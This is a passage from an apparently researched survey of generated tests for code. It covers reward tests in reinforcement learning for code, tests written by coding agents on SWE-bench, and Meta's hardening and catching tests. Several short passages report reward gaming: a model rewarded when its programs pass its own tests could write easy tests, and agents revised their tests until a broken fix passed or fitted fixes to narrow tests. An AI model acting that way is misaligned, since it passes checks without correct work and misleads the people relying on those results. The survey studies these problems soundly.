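HardTests accepted more of the correct human-written programs but was no better than TACO at rejecting wrong ones. It improved most on the weak model's programs. On the hardest problems, only 11% of the Qwen programs that passed the CodeContests tests were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed HardTests. A weak model writes few correct programs for hard problems, so even if the tests accept only a small share of the wrong ones, most rewards go to wrong programs.

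CodeContests looks much better here than in the other study, where the tests for about 40% of its problems rejected nearly every correct program. This comparison used only Codeforces problems that were in all three sets, which probably excluded many broken ones. For the problems from AtCoder, another contest site, He and colleagues had to rebuild the CodeContests procedure.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests, and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. With one attempt per problem, it solved 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training on TACO's tests and 39.4% after training on HardTests, a gain of one problem over the untrained model. The difference was clearer with ten attempts per problem, when it solved 56.2% before training, 57.1% after TACO's tests and 64.8% after HardTests.

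*AetherCode* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of programming contest problems, reports that its generated tests, after revision by experts, accept every correct program and reject every wrong one among the solutions collected for the benchmark. This doesn't guarantee the same result on programs outside that collection.

### Tests built from faulty programs

A generator that works only from a problem statement has to guess which mistakes programmers will make. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, start from the mistakes instead. Their method, RobustTests, extends CodeContests+ in five steps:

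1. Kimi K2, an open model, writes subtly wrong programs for each problem. The system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests and fail others, and only one from each group that fails the same tests.
2. The model sees the wrong programs beside the reference solution and writes tests that should separate them.
3. A validator, also written by a model, removes inputs that break the problem's rules.
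4. The system replaces each expected output with the reference solution's answer and drops any test that none of the wrong programs fails.
5. It groups the remaining tests by which wrong programs they catch, then takes tests from each group in turn until it has about 40.

The wrong programs act like the mutants in mutation testing, except that a model introduces the faults, which can be errors in an algorithm's design as well as in a single line.

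The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems, with eight attempts per problem, and capped each competing test set at about 40 tests. They first selected problems that the model solved in 20% to 90% of attempts, as judged by the old tests. This selection should already have removed most problems with a broken old test.

| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | 65.75% |
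| HardTests method | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O, which revises tests after running them on right and wrong programs | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | 68.39% |

In a later comparison, the HardTests method did no better than asking a model for tests directly, although its own evaluation had found a large advantage. The later comparison used a stronger model. It also capped the number of tests and used a reimplementation of HardTests, both of which may have weakened the method.

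The comparison also slightly favours RobustTests, because it gave partial credit during training while the other methods used an all-or-nothing reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, RobustTests scored 67.84%, 1.6 points ahead of the next best method. Removing the new tests lowered this score to 66.91%, and removing the selection by groups lowered it to 66.82%. Removing both gives the CodeContests+ result, 65.41%. Each part adds about a point, a small enough difference that repeated training runs would help confirm it.

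### The invalid tests that remained

For each problem, the pipeline started with about 200 generated tests, and the validator rejected around 30% of them. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand, about 10% were still invalid. With 40 tests per problem and independent errors, a correct program could pass every test on only about 50 of the 3,300 problems (the first row of the arithmetic above). Yet training with an all-or-nothing reward on these tests worked better than training on CodeContests+, so most of the invalid tests probably belonged to a minority of problems.

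One of their examples shows how an invalid test gets through. The problem describes a loop-free network of points and gives the sum of each point's distances to all the others. The program must find the length of each link, which is guaranteed to be a whole number of at least 1.

The invalid test has eight points in a row, and the sums for the first two are 32 and 28. Moving from the first point to the second brings seven points closer by the length w of the link and takes one further away by the same length, so the sums differ by 6w. Since 6w = 4, w would have to be two thirds, which no valid network allows. The reference solution still divides, rounds and returns 0, and the system stored 0 as the expected output, so a correct program that rounds differently fails the test.

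The validator checked that the network was connected and that the numbers were in range, but not that whole-number lengths existed. Checking the output would have caught this test, since 0 isn't an allowed length. Another test in the paper, which the researchers print as an ordinary example, has the same defect. It has six points in a row, and the sums for the first two are 15 and 12, which requires a link of length 0.75.

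The reference solution passed every test, so running it could not expose the invalid ones. Dropping the tests that no wrong program fails doesn't help either. It may even favour invalid tests, because any program that rounds differently from the reference solution fails a test with an arbitrary expected output, and the test then appears good at catching faults.

Checking generated tests against several correct programs would reveal more faulty tests than checking them against one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the model proposes inputs and human solutions determine the expected outputs. The pipeline removes generated tests that many known-correct programs fail, but abandons the problem if the removals would exceed a fixed limit. On one problem, the new tests rejected many wrong programs that had previously been accepted, and almost no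 correct ones. On another, they caught a wrong program only by using inputs so demanding that most correct programs also ran out of time.

### Partial credit

Since some invalid tests will survive any filter, Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward:

- 1.1 for a program that passes all the tests
- −0.1 for a program that passes none
- 0.1 × the share of tests passed for any other program

With partial credit, correct programs can still score higher than wrong ones when a test is invalid, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. A correct program that fails one invalid test out of 40 gets 0.0975 instead of 1.1. Suppose two of eight programs are correct and pass 39 tests, and the other six are wrong and pass 20. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the correct programs get 0.0975 and the wrong ones get 0.05.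 After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, these rewards become +1.73 and −0.58, the same as they would be without the invalid test. This may be why results stayed stable when the researchers varied the partial-credit weight of 0.1 between 0.05 and 0.20, but fell clearly when they set it to zero.

The next table gives LiveCodeBench scores for both rewards.

| Tests | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Gain |
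|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% | 66.30% | 0.89 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02% | 67.21% | 1.19 |
| RobustTests | 67.84% | 68.39% | 0.55 |

Partial credit helped most when invalid tests were left in. The pattern is stronger on the researchers' Codeforces problems, where the score rose by about 2.2 points in the first two rows and by 0.03 in the last. The validator mattered more than partial credit. Removing it lowered scores by 1.8 points with the all-or-nothing reward and by 1.2 with partial credit.

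Partial credit can give a high reward to a program that makes no attempt to solve the problem. If 36 of 40 tests expect "No", a program that always prints "No" earns more than a serious attempt with a bug that affects half the inputs. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) discusses the tradeoff between partial credit, which can give a misleading signal, and an all-or-nothing reward, which gives no signal on problems that no attempt solves. Partial credit clearly did better in the experiments in *PaCoRe* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model.

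### Where other developers get their tests

Several recent technical reports describe how developers prepare tests for training, and most rely on programs that the developers already trust. PaCoRe used a generator and a validator in the style of CodeContests+ to prepare tests for about 5,000 Codeforces problems, then checked the tests on both correct and incorrect submissions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) used models to invent whole problems, sometimes by combining two existing ones, together with solutions and tests, and checked the tests with known-correct solutions.

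*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model, mostly takes its tests from earlier collections. Nearly all of its problems that ask for a function come from a set whose builders developed the tests adversarially. Another 32% of its problems come from real contests. A developer who reuses collections inherits any errors the original builders missed.

A newly invented problem may have no trusted solution. In *X-Coder* (2026), a model writes the problem, the inputs and several candidate solutions, and the candidates' most common output becomes the provisional expected result. If most of the candidates misread the problem in the same way, training will reward that misreading.

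### Does stricter grading change the model?

The SWE-Gym experiment in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* separates two effects of better tests. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three sets of 512 tasks of similar difficulty: the original tasks, audited tasks, and audited tasks with extra tests to catch incorrect patches. About a quarter of the patches that passed the original tests were wrong.

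The extra tests caught a quarter of these false acceptances and lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by 13 points. When the researchers applied the same tests to patches from the model trained without them, its reward fell by about as much. In this experiment, the stricter tests made the reward more accurate but did not teach the model to avoid the faults. Tests that caught more of the wrong patches might have had a larger effect.

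### Training the program writer and the test writer together

Training can also improve the tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a method called CURE to train one model to write both code and unit tests. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on all 16 tests and on the ground-truth tests that come with the task.

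A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. For the test writer, the system counts a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. If W programs are wrong and P of those pass a generated test, the test earns

- W − P if every correct program passes it
- −P if any correct program fails it

The table applies this to the eight shop programs, assuming the ground-truth tests include an order of exactly 50. The last column shows a simpler reward of 1 for any test that all correct programs pass.

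| Generated test | CURE's reward | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 gives 0 (fault-revealing) | 5 − 0 = 5 | 1 |
| 80 gives 0 (weak) | 5 − 5 = 0 | 1 |
| 30 gives 0 (invalid) | 0 | 0 |
| 50 gives 5 (fault-enforcing) | −5 | 0 |

The simpler reward gives as much credit for a weak test as for one that reveals faults, so the model can earn it with trivial tests. In the CURE experiment, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests after training with the simpler reward and 36.5% after training with CURE's reward. They passed 14.7% and 9.1% of incorrect tests, respectively.

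CURE's formula estimates a quantity μ, where p is the chance that a generated test is correct, q₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and q₀ the chance that it passes an incorrect one:

μ = p(1 − q₁) − (1 − p)q₀

A correct program passes a test with probability p, and a wrong one with probability pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀. The difference between these probabilities is μ, so μ is the average discriminative power that Sun and colleagues use to choose among candidate programs.

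The ground-truth tests keep the program writer and the test writer from being rewarded for the same error. If the system instead counted a program as correct whenever it passed the model's own tests, five programs with `total > 50` would pass the test "50 gives 5", and both the programs and the test would earn rewards. The ground-truth tests must also be strong. If they covered only orders of 80 and 20, all eight programs would count as correct, W would be 0, and no generated test could earn a reward. CURE needs no ground-truth code, as its abstract says, but it does need ground-truth tests. The training problems came from CodeContests, so some of those tests may be wrong too.

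After training, Qwen2.5-14B wrote far more accurate tests and somewhat better programs. The last two columns give the share of problems solved by a single program and by the best of 16 programs, chosen using the model's own tests.

| Problem set | Correct tests | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 36% → 81% | 34% → 41% | 45% → 51% |
| CodeContests | 44% → 86% | 26% → 32% | 33% → 44% |
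| Codeforces | 21% → 82% | 7% → 12% | 13% → 26% |

Later methods set the program writer and the test writer against each other more explicitly. In *ATGen* (2025), the test writer is rewarded both for correct expected outputs and for breaking programs. The program writer looks for new programs that pass the current test but fail a trusted suite, which again serves as the outside standard. *Code-A1* (2026) uses separate models with opposing goals to write programs and tests, because a single model rewarded when its programs pass its own tests could write easy tests.

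Wang and colleagues used generated tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests, and after 150 steps the 14B model had improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests. This is surprising, because only 72% of the smaller model's tests were correct on CodeContests problems. If the errors were independent, a correct program would pass all 16 tests only 0.5% of the time. But a reward that counts passes, as CURE's does for programs, is less sensitive to such errors. The run was also short, so the model had little time to find weaknesses in the tests. And the test writer was itself trained on ground-truth tests, so the experiment doesn't show that training works without them. The researchers list training without any such labels as future work.

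## Tests that coding agents write while fixing issues

A coding agent working on an issue often writes tests for its own use, runs them and changes its patch in response. SWE-bench doesn't count these tests, so they are worth writing there only if they lead to better patches, and every step the agent spends on them costs money.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. All runs used mini-SWE-agent, a small program that lets a model read files, edit them and run code using only the command line. Its standard prompt includes the instruction to "test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust" and leaves other testing decisions to the model.

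### Six models, one agent program

The researchers took 3,000 runs from a public leaderboard, choosing the best model from each of the six leading families in December 2025. They searched the logs for commands that create a whole Python file, and counted a file as a test if its name began with `test` or ended in `_test.py` or `tests.py`. This method misses checks that an agent types directly into the command line, runs of the project's existing tests, and scripts with other names, such as `reproduce.py`.

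| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Test files per such task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 3.5 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 2.0 | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 1.6 | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 3.6 | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 5.2 | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 3.7 | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 tasks, but the share of tasks it solved came within 2.6 percentage points of that of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote them for 418. The three models that wrote test files for the most tasks solved the fewest. This doesn't show that writing tests hurts performance, because the comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways.

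Comparing runs of the same model, however, gives slight evidence that writing tests helps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76% of the tasks for which it wrote a test file and 68% of the others. For DeepSeek, the figures were 63% and 40%. But the tests may not be the reason, since an agent that gets stuck early may never write any. Agents also ran their test files more often on tasks they failed to solve than on tasks they solved (6.5 times on average, compared with 4.8), probably because hard tasks lead to more attempts.

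### What the test files contain

The researchers counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 print statements in the test files of the five models other than GPT-5.2, or about five prints for every assertion. They counted only prints that display a value from the running program, not those of fixed text such as a heading. The ratio ranged from 3 for Gemini 3 Pro to more than 6 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Between 70% and 78% of the prints showed concrete values, such as a function's result or an object's field.

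An agent checking the shipping function might therefore write `print(shipping(50))` instead of an assertion. The command line shows 5, and the agent has to decide whether that is right. It doesn't have to predict the output before running the code, which models often get wrong when the output is long or complicated. But an agent that has misread the rule as "above 50" will accept the 5. A file that only prints the value also won't fail if that value later changes.

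Agents use the test files they write while fixing issues mostly to see what the program does. The files contain some real checks, and more than half of the assertions in each model's files require an exact value, but a reviewer couldn't treat a typical file as evidence that the patch is correct. Chen and colleagues counted statements in the files without tracing whether the printed values changed the agent's next edit, so the counts don't show how much seeing the output helped.

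### Telling agents to test more or less

For the remaining 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts. The table compares each model's results with the new prompt to its original results on the same 500 tasks.

| Model and instruction | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
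|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no tests | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no tests | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

The models nearly always wrote tests when told to, but they were less reliable when told not to, and Kimi still created test files for 30% of the tasks. If the instruction affected only the creation of test files, the 2.6-point fall in Kimi's score would correspond to a fall of about 4 points for an agent that always followed it.

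None of the four changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant, but an experiment of this size would usually miss a real effect of 2 or 3 points. The comparison depends only on tasks whose outcome changed. Kimi solved 43 tasks that it had failed before and failed 56 that it had solved before. If each of these 99 changes were a coin toss, the two numbers would typically differ by about √99, or 10. The difference would have to reach about 20 tasks, or 4 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a little more after the researchers' correction for testing four models.

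Based on the intervals, banning test files probably lowers Kimi's score by no more than about 6 points and raises it by no more than about 1. A loss of 5 points is still possible, which would be nearly twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both models that were banned from writing test files solved fewer tasks, so the files may help a little.

Many outcomes would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4-mini five times on the same 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro, using identical instructions. It solved 24% of the issues every time and 58% at least once, so about a third were solved in some runs but not others. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task. Some of their original runs also used an older release of mini-SWE-agent or a different route to the model.

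Looking only at the tasks where an agent obeyed doesn't solve this problem. DeepSeek solved 21 fewer of the 373 tasks on which it stopped writing test files, but it solved 8 more of the 54 tasks on which it wrote none in either run, and test files can't explain that second change.

The ban still allowed agents to run the project's own tests or type a quick check into the command line, so the experiment measures what new test files add to these other ways of checking.

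The effect on token use is much clearer. Without test files, Kimi made 30 model calls per task instead of 47 and used 43% fewer output tokens, while DeepSeek used 14% fewer. An agent normally sends its history back to the model at each step, so the output of an early test adds input tokens at every later step. Removing test files shortens the run and the history, which is why Kimi's input tokens fell by more than its calls. Kimi used about 1.05 million input tokens per solved task with test files and 0.56 million without. GPT-5.2 used 20% more output tokens when told to write tests but solved the same number of tasks, gaining 27 and losing 27.

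### Tests that reproduce the reported bug

A bug-reproducing test, written from the issue report to reveal the fault, should be more useful to an agent than a file of printed values.

Models used to be poor at writing such tests. For *TDD-Bench Verified*, Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) collected 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified and gave a model each issue with the old code. A test succeeded if it was fault-revealing when judged against the developers' fix, which the model never saw. GPT-4o succeeded on 23.6% of the issues. Its successful tests ran more than 90% of the lines that the fix changed, about as many as the developers' tests did, while its other tests ran fewer than 60%.

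Newer systems do much better on SWT-bench Verified, a similar benchmark drawn from the same issues. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a success rate of 45.5% for AssertFlip with GPT-4o. Models tend to write tests that pass, so AssertFlip asks for a test that passes on the faulty code and then reverses the assertion. With GPT-5-mini, the general coding agent OpenHands reaches 62.4% and ReProAgent 70.3%, the latter at an average cost of 14 cents per issue.

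ReProAgent looks for the faulty code, works out the cause, plans a test and then writes and runs it. The bug hasn't been fixed yet, so if the test passes, the agent revises it. If the test fails, the model checks whether the failure matches the issue, since a missing package or a typing error would also make it fail. Without this last stage of running, reviewing and revising, the success rate with another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 60% to 23%.

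Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, sorted 435 failed attempts by AssertFlip and OpenHands to reproduce bugs with tests. The most common causes were mechanical problems, such as a wrong file path or no test at all, and mistakes in the test's inputs, assertions or logic. Misunderstood requirements were less common.

Even at a 70% success rate, an agent fails to write a valid test for about three issues in ten, and it can't be sure which ones because it doesn't have the correct fix.

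### What happens when agents use these tests

Mini-SWE-agent normally tries to reproduce the bug. Guo and colleagues first replaced this step with one of three specialised test generators. With GPT-5.4 on 100 issues, the original agent solved 74, and the versions with generators solved 71, 71 and 73. The differences are too small to show that the generators did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

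The researchers then separated the issues where a generator wrote a fault-revealing test from those where its test was invalid. With invalid tests, the agent did slightly worse for all three generators, as one would expect of an agent trying to satisfy a wrong test. With fault-revealing tests, it solved between one fewer and two more issues, depending on the generator.

A correct test can still lead to a wrong patch if it covers only part of the bug. In one Django issue, the admin pages displayed Chinese text in stored data as codes instead of readable characters. The bug affected both the editing form and the read-only page, whose code is in different files. The generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted the patch, leaving the read-only page broken.

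SWE-Doctor, the agent that Guo and colleagues then built, uses the tests in three stages:

1. It splits the issue into separate requirements and writes a test for each one, checking that the test fails for the intended reason.
2. It runs each test in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and displays its variables, and records where the fault seems to be and how it leads to the failure.
3. It gives mini-SWE-agent the requirements and the debugging records, and asks it to check every requirement before submitting the patch.

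In the Django case, a list of requirements might have included the read-only page. The table shows the share of bug-fixing issues solved, for 436 issues in SWE-bench Verified and 107 Python issues in SWE-bench Pro. An issue counts as solved if the fix passes the benchmark's hidden tests, which also have faults.

| Model | Verified, mini-SWE-agent | Verified, SWE-Doctor | Pro, mini-SWE-agent | Pro, SWE-Doctor |
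|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 77.5% | 55.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 70.0% | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 77.3% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 78.2% | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| Average | 73.7% | 75.7% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

SWE-Doctor did better than mini-SWE-agent with every model on both benchmarks. The gain was small on Verified and about 9 points on Pro, though with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gain on Pro was a single issue. SWE-Doctor also beat the newer live-SWE-agent by an average of 3.9 points on Verified and 8.0 on Pro. When Guo and colleagues repeated the runs five times on 50 Pro issues, SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0% and mini-SWE-agent 42.4%. SWE-Doctor cost more per issue, at 43 cents compared with 23 on Verified and 64 cents compared with 52 on Pro.

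Other experiments also found gains from bug-reproducing tests. Zhang and colleagues gave ReProAgent's tests to three repair systems that used Qwen3-Coder, and measured the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved out of 500:

| Repair system | How it used the tests | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | In the prompt | 317 | 327 |
| Agentless | To filter finished patches | 188 | 201 |
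| A simple repair loop | To reject a patch and try again, up to five times | 194 | 226 |

The simple loop gained the most, but it had no feedback without the tests. SWE-agent, the strongest of the three, gained 10 tasks. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a change of that size could easily be chance.

### Choosing a patch with the agent's own test

A test can also help someone choose among several patches after the agent has finished. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, studied this on 120 bugs inside Google, with Gemini 2.5 Pro making 20 attempts at each bug. They told the agent to write only a fix, a fix and a test in a set order, or a fix and a test in any order. It fixed about as many bugs under each instruction, but took more steps when it began with the test. When it could choose the order, it usually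 wrote the fix first.

When the agent could choose whether to write the test or the fix first, 18% of its patches passed the developers' hidden test. Among patches with a test that failed on the old code and passed on the agent's fix, 44% passed the hidden test. The agent's test may not have caused the better fix, since simple bugs make both easier to write, but the difference also appeared among patches for the same bug. A company can therefore use such tests to choose between patches.

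The signal does not guarantee a correct patch, since more than half of the patches with such a test were still wrong. In runs that the agent finished, only 45% of these tests also passed with the developers' fix. Agents sometimes fitted the fix to their own narrow test, or revised the test until a broken fix passed it. An agent can thus make the same misreading in a patch and its tests, as a model can in a program and its tests.

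In Google's sample of runs that ended without a test, the agent had usually written one and then deleted it as a temporary file. Google's code reviewers strongly prefer patches that come with tests, so keeping the test has value there that a benchmark score doesn't measure.

### How the two findings fit together

The results of Chen and colleagues and Guo and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. SWE-Doctor's average gain on SWE-bench Verified was 2 points, and Chen and colleagues' prompt experiment on the same benchmark was too small to detect a difference of that size. SWE-Doctor's large gain came on SWE-bench Pro, which Chen and colleagues didn't use.

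The experiments also made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues took away new test files from agents that could still check their work in other ways. Guo and colleagues compared SWE-Doctor with an agent that already tries to reproduce the bug. Neither study compared an agent that tests with one that can't run any code, so neither measured the full value of testing.

How an agent uses a test seems to matter more than whether it writes one. In the trial with the three generators, using a single test as a target added nothing, even when the test was correct. SWE-Doctor used its tests to observe the program as it ran, and on SWE-bench Pro it gained about as much over mini-SWE-agent on issues where its tests were invalid (9.2 points) as on issues where they were fault-revealing (8.3 points). Ordinary agents also observe the program, but less systematically, through print statements in their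 test files.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. Guo and colleagues removed parts of SWE-Doctor in turn on 50 issues with GPT-5.4-mini. The full system solved 56%, the version without the debugger 48%, and mini-SWE-agent 44%, so the debugger added four solved issues. They didn't try a version with the list of requirements and the final check but no tests, so some of the gain may come from reminding the model of everything the issue requires, which would take much less work than writing and debugging tests.

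GPT-5.2's result is also unexplained. The model may have checked its patches with commands that the researchers' rule didn't count, or it may have needed fewer checks because it reasoned well about the code. It may also have memorized some of the fixes, as OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests. Repeating the prompt experiment on new issues, with several runs per task, would help separate these explanations.

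## Generated tests in code review at Meta

Coding agents use their tests while they work on a patch, but a company can also generate tests later, during code review. Meta generates two kinds at this stage. Some are added to the code base after an engineer accepts them. Others check a single proposed change and are useful only if they fail.

### Tests that should pass and tests that should fail

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* distinguishes hardening tests from catching tests. A hardening test is a regression test that passes on the current code and guards against bugs introduced later. A catching test, in the form Meta uses, should fail on a proposed change and pass on the version before it.

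Suppose the shop's shipping function is correct, with `>= 50`, and a programmer submits a change called "Add express shipping". Ordinary orders should cost what they did before, but while rewriting the function the programmer types `> 50`. The test "50 gives 0" passes on the old version and fails on the new one. Any failure of this kind is a candidate catch, and it becomes a confirmed catch if it reveals a real bug. (Meta's papers call them weak and strong catches.)

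If the change had been called "Free shipping now starts at 60", the same test would have failed in the same way, but the failure would have been a false alarm. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to know what the change was for.

A tool that keeps only passing tests would have discarded "50 gives 0". Catching tests avoid this problem by taking the expected result from the old version, but this also limits what they can find. Express shipping has no old price to compare with, so a wrong price for it goes unnoticed. If the old version has a bug, a test based on it can fail when the bug is fixed. For example, if the shop had started with `> 50`, correcting it would break the test "50 gives 5". The failure would look like a catch, but the test would be fault-enforcing. *Harden and Catch* also covers tests for faults in new features, but the system that Meta deployed looks only for regressions.

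### ACH and the privacy tests

Meta deployed hardening tests first. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a tool called ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener), which they ran on 10,795 classes of Android code in late 2024. Instead of using mutants to rate existing tests, ACH makes a mutant first and then asks for a test that kills it, in three steps that all use Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model:

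1. The model reads a class, its tests and an example of a past privacy bug, and plants a similar bug in the class. ACH keeps the mutant only if the code still builds and the existing tests still pass.
2. The model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original at all.
3. The model writes a test that passes on the original class and fails on the mutant.

The first step left 9,095 mutants and the second left 4,660, from which ACH produced 571 tests. Nearly half (277) added no line coverage, so a tool that selected tests by coverage would have discarded them.

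The second step had a weakness. The researchers examined 381 mutants by hand and found that in 93 of them the model had added only a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that it hadn't introduced. These comments could mislead the model that judged equivalence. Removing them and comparing each mutant's text with the original first raised the share of equivalent mutants that ACH detected from 47% to 96%.

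In December 2024, engineers on two teams reviewed 191 of the tests as they would any other proposed code.

| Team | Tests reviewed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| WhatsApp | 91 | 50 (55%) |
| Both | 191 | 140 (73%) |

Foster and colleagues suggest that the two teams may have different habits about which tests they accept into their code. Acceptance depended little on whether a test was relevant to privacy. The engineers rated only 36% of the tests as possibly or definitely related to privacy, and accepted many of the others because those tests added coverage or checked a tricky corner case.

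An acceptance rate shows that engineers thought the tests were worth keeping, but the expected results could still be wrong because ACH, like other regression test generators, assumes that the existing code is correct. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) describes plans to extend ACH to more programming languages and to areas other than privacy.

### From a risky change to a question

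*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the catching system, which has run on Meta's backend code since September 2025. The steps below use the express-shipping change as an example.

1. **Pick risky changes.** A tool trained on earlier code changes flags those that could cause a severe failure. The system works through the previous day's flagged changes overnight, when Meta has spare computing capacity.
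2. **Infer the intent.** A language model reads the code, the title and the summary, and states what the change is for: add an express option and leave other prices alone.
3. **List what could go wrong.** The free-shipping limit might move by accident.
4. **Turn each risk into a mutant.** The model edits the old version so that it contains the mistake, here by changing `>=` to `>`.
5. **Write tests that kill the mutants.** Each test has to pass on the old version and fail on the mutant, as "50 gives 0" does.
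6. **Run the tests on the proposed change.** Each one that fails is a candidate catch.
7. **Filter the failures.** Rules and language models score each candidate, and a person at Meta decides which ones to pursue.
8. **Ask the engineer.** A short chat message describes the new behaviour and asks whether it is expected, for example: "An order of 50 used to ship free and now costs 5. Is that intended?"

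The real bug in a change may not match any of the mutants. Becker and colleagues assume that tests able to detect small artificial faults will often detect real ones too. On the Defects4J bugs, this relationship was fairly weak for tests written by a single model.

Steps 4 and 5 avoid a recurring problem in the earlier experiments. The tests have to pass on the old version, so their expected results can't come from a bug in the new code. But the bug can still affect step 2, where the model infers the programmer's intent partly from the changed code. The model might conclude that the programmer wanted orders of 50 to pay, just as a docstring written from buggy code sometimes describes the bug as intended. The models that filter the failures also receive the inferred intent, so they might then dismiss a correct test. Becker and colleagues call their method of inferring intent a baseline. It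 doesn't use task descriptions or discussions between engineers, which might state the purpose independently of the code.

*Harden and Catch* puts the typical wait for a first human review at about eight hours, and a test is useful if it arrives before that review. An overnight run can finish too late when an engineer submits a change in the morning and gets a review that afternoon.

Meta also runs a simpler workflow called "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change). It skips steps 2 to 4 and treats the proposed change as the mutant, so the goal is any test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

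### How often the tests failed as intended

Becker and colleagues compared the two workflows with tests from Meta's older tools, which had no information about the proposed change. These tools included ACH and TestGen-LLM, which writes tests to raise coverage. They also ran TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement. Finally, they counted the tests that ACH had discarded for failing on a change, and checked how many of those passed on the version before it.

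| Source of the tests | Tests | Candidate catches | Changes with a candidate catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware workflow | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |
| Simpler workflow | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| TestGen-LLM, no new coverage required | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| TestGen-LLM, new coverage required | 1,440 | 14 (0.9%) | Not given |
| ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
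| Tests ACH had discarded | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | Not given |

More than half of the 22,126 tests were ones that ACH had discarded, so the total overstates the size of the trial of catching tests. The two workflows designed to catch bugs wrote 2,432 tests and produced 93 candidate catches. The percentages in the last column exclude changes for which a workflow produced no test.

Becker and colleagues report a fourfold improvement over hardening tests, with 3.8% of tests from the two new workflows becoming candidate catches, compared with roughly 1% from ACH and the standard version of TestGen-LLM. The improvement is smaller against TestGen-LLM without its coverage requirement. The intent-aware workflow found candidate catches for about twice the share of changes that this version did, while the simpler workflow was only slightly ahead of it (4.0% against 3.6%). It isn't clear why the simpler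 workflow, which aims directly at making the change fail, found candidate catches for only half as many changes as the intent-aware one.

The fourfold figure counts candidate catches, nearly all of which were false alarms. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presented it as a rise in bug detection. The experiment didn't measure how many real bugs each method found, so it can't show that bug detection rose.

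### Filtering out the false alarms

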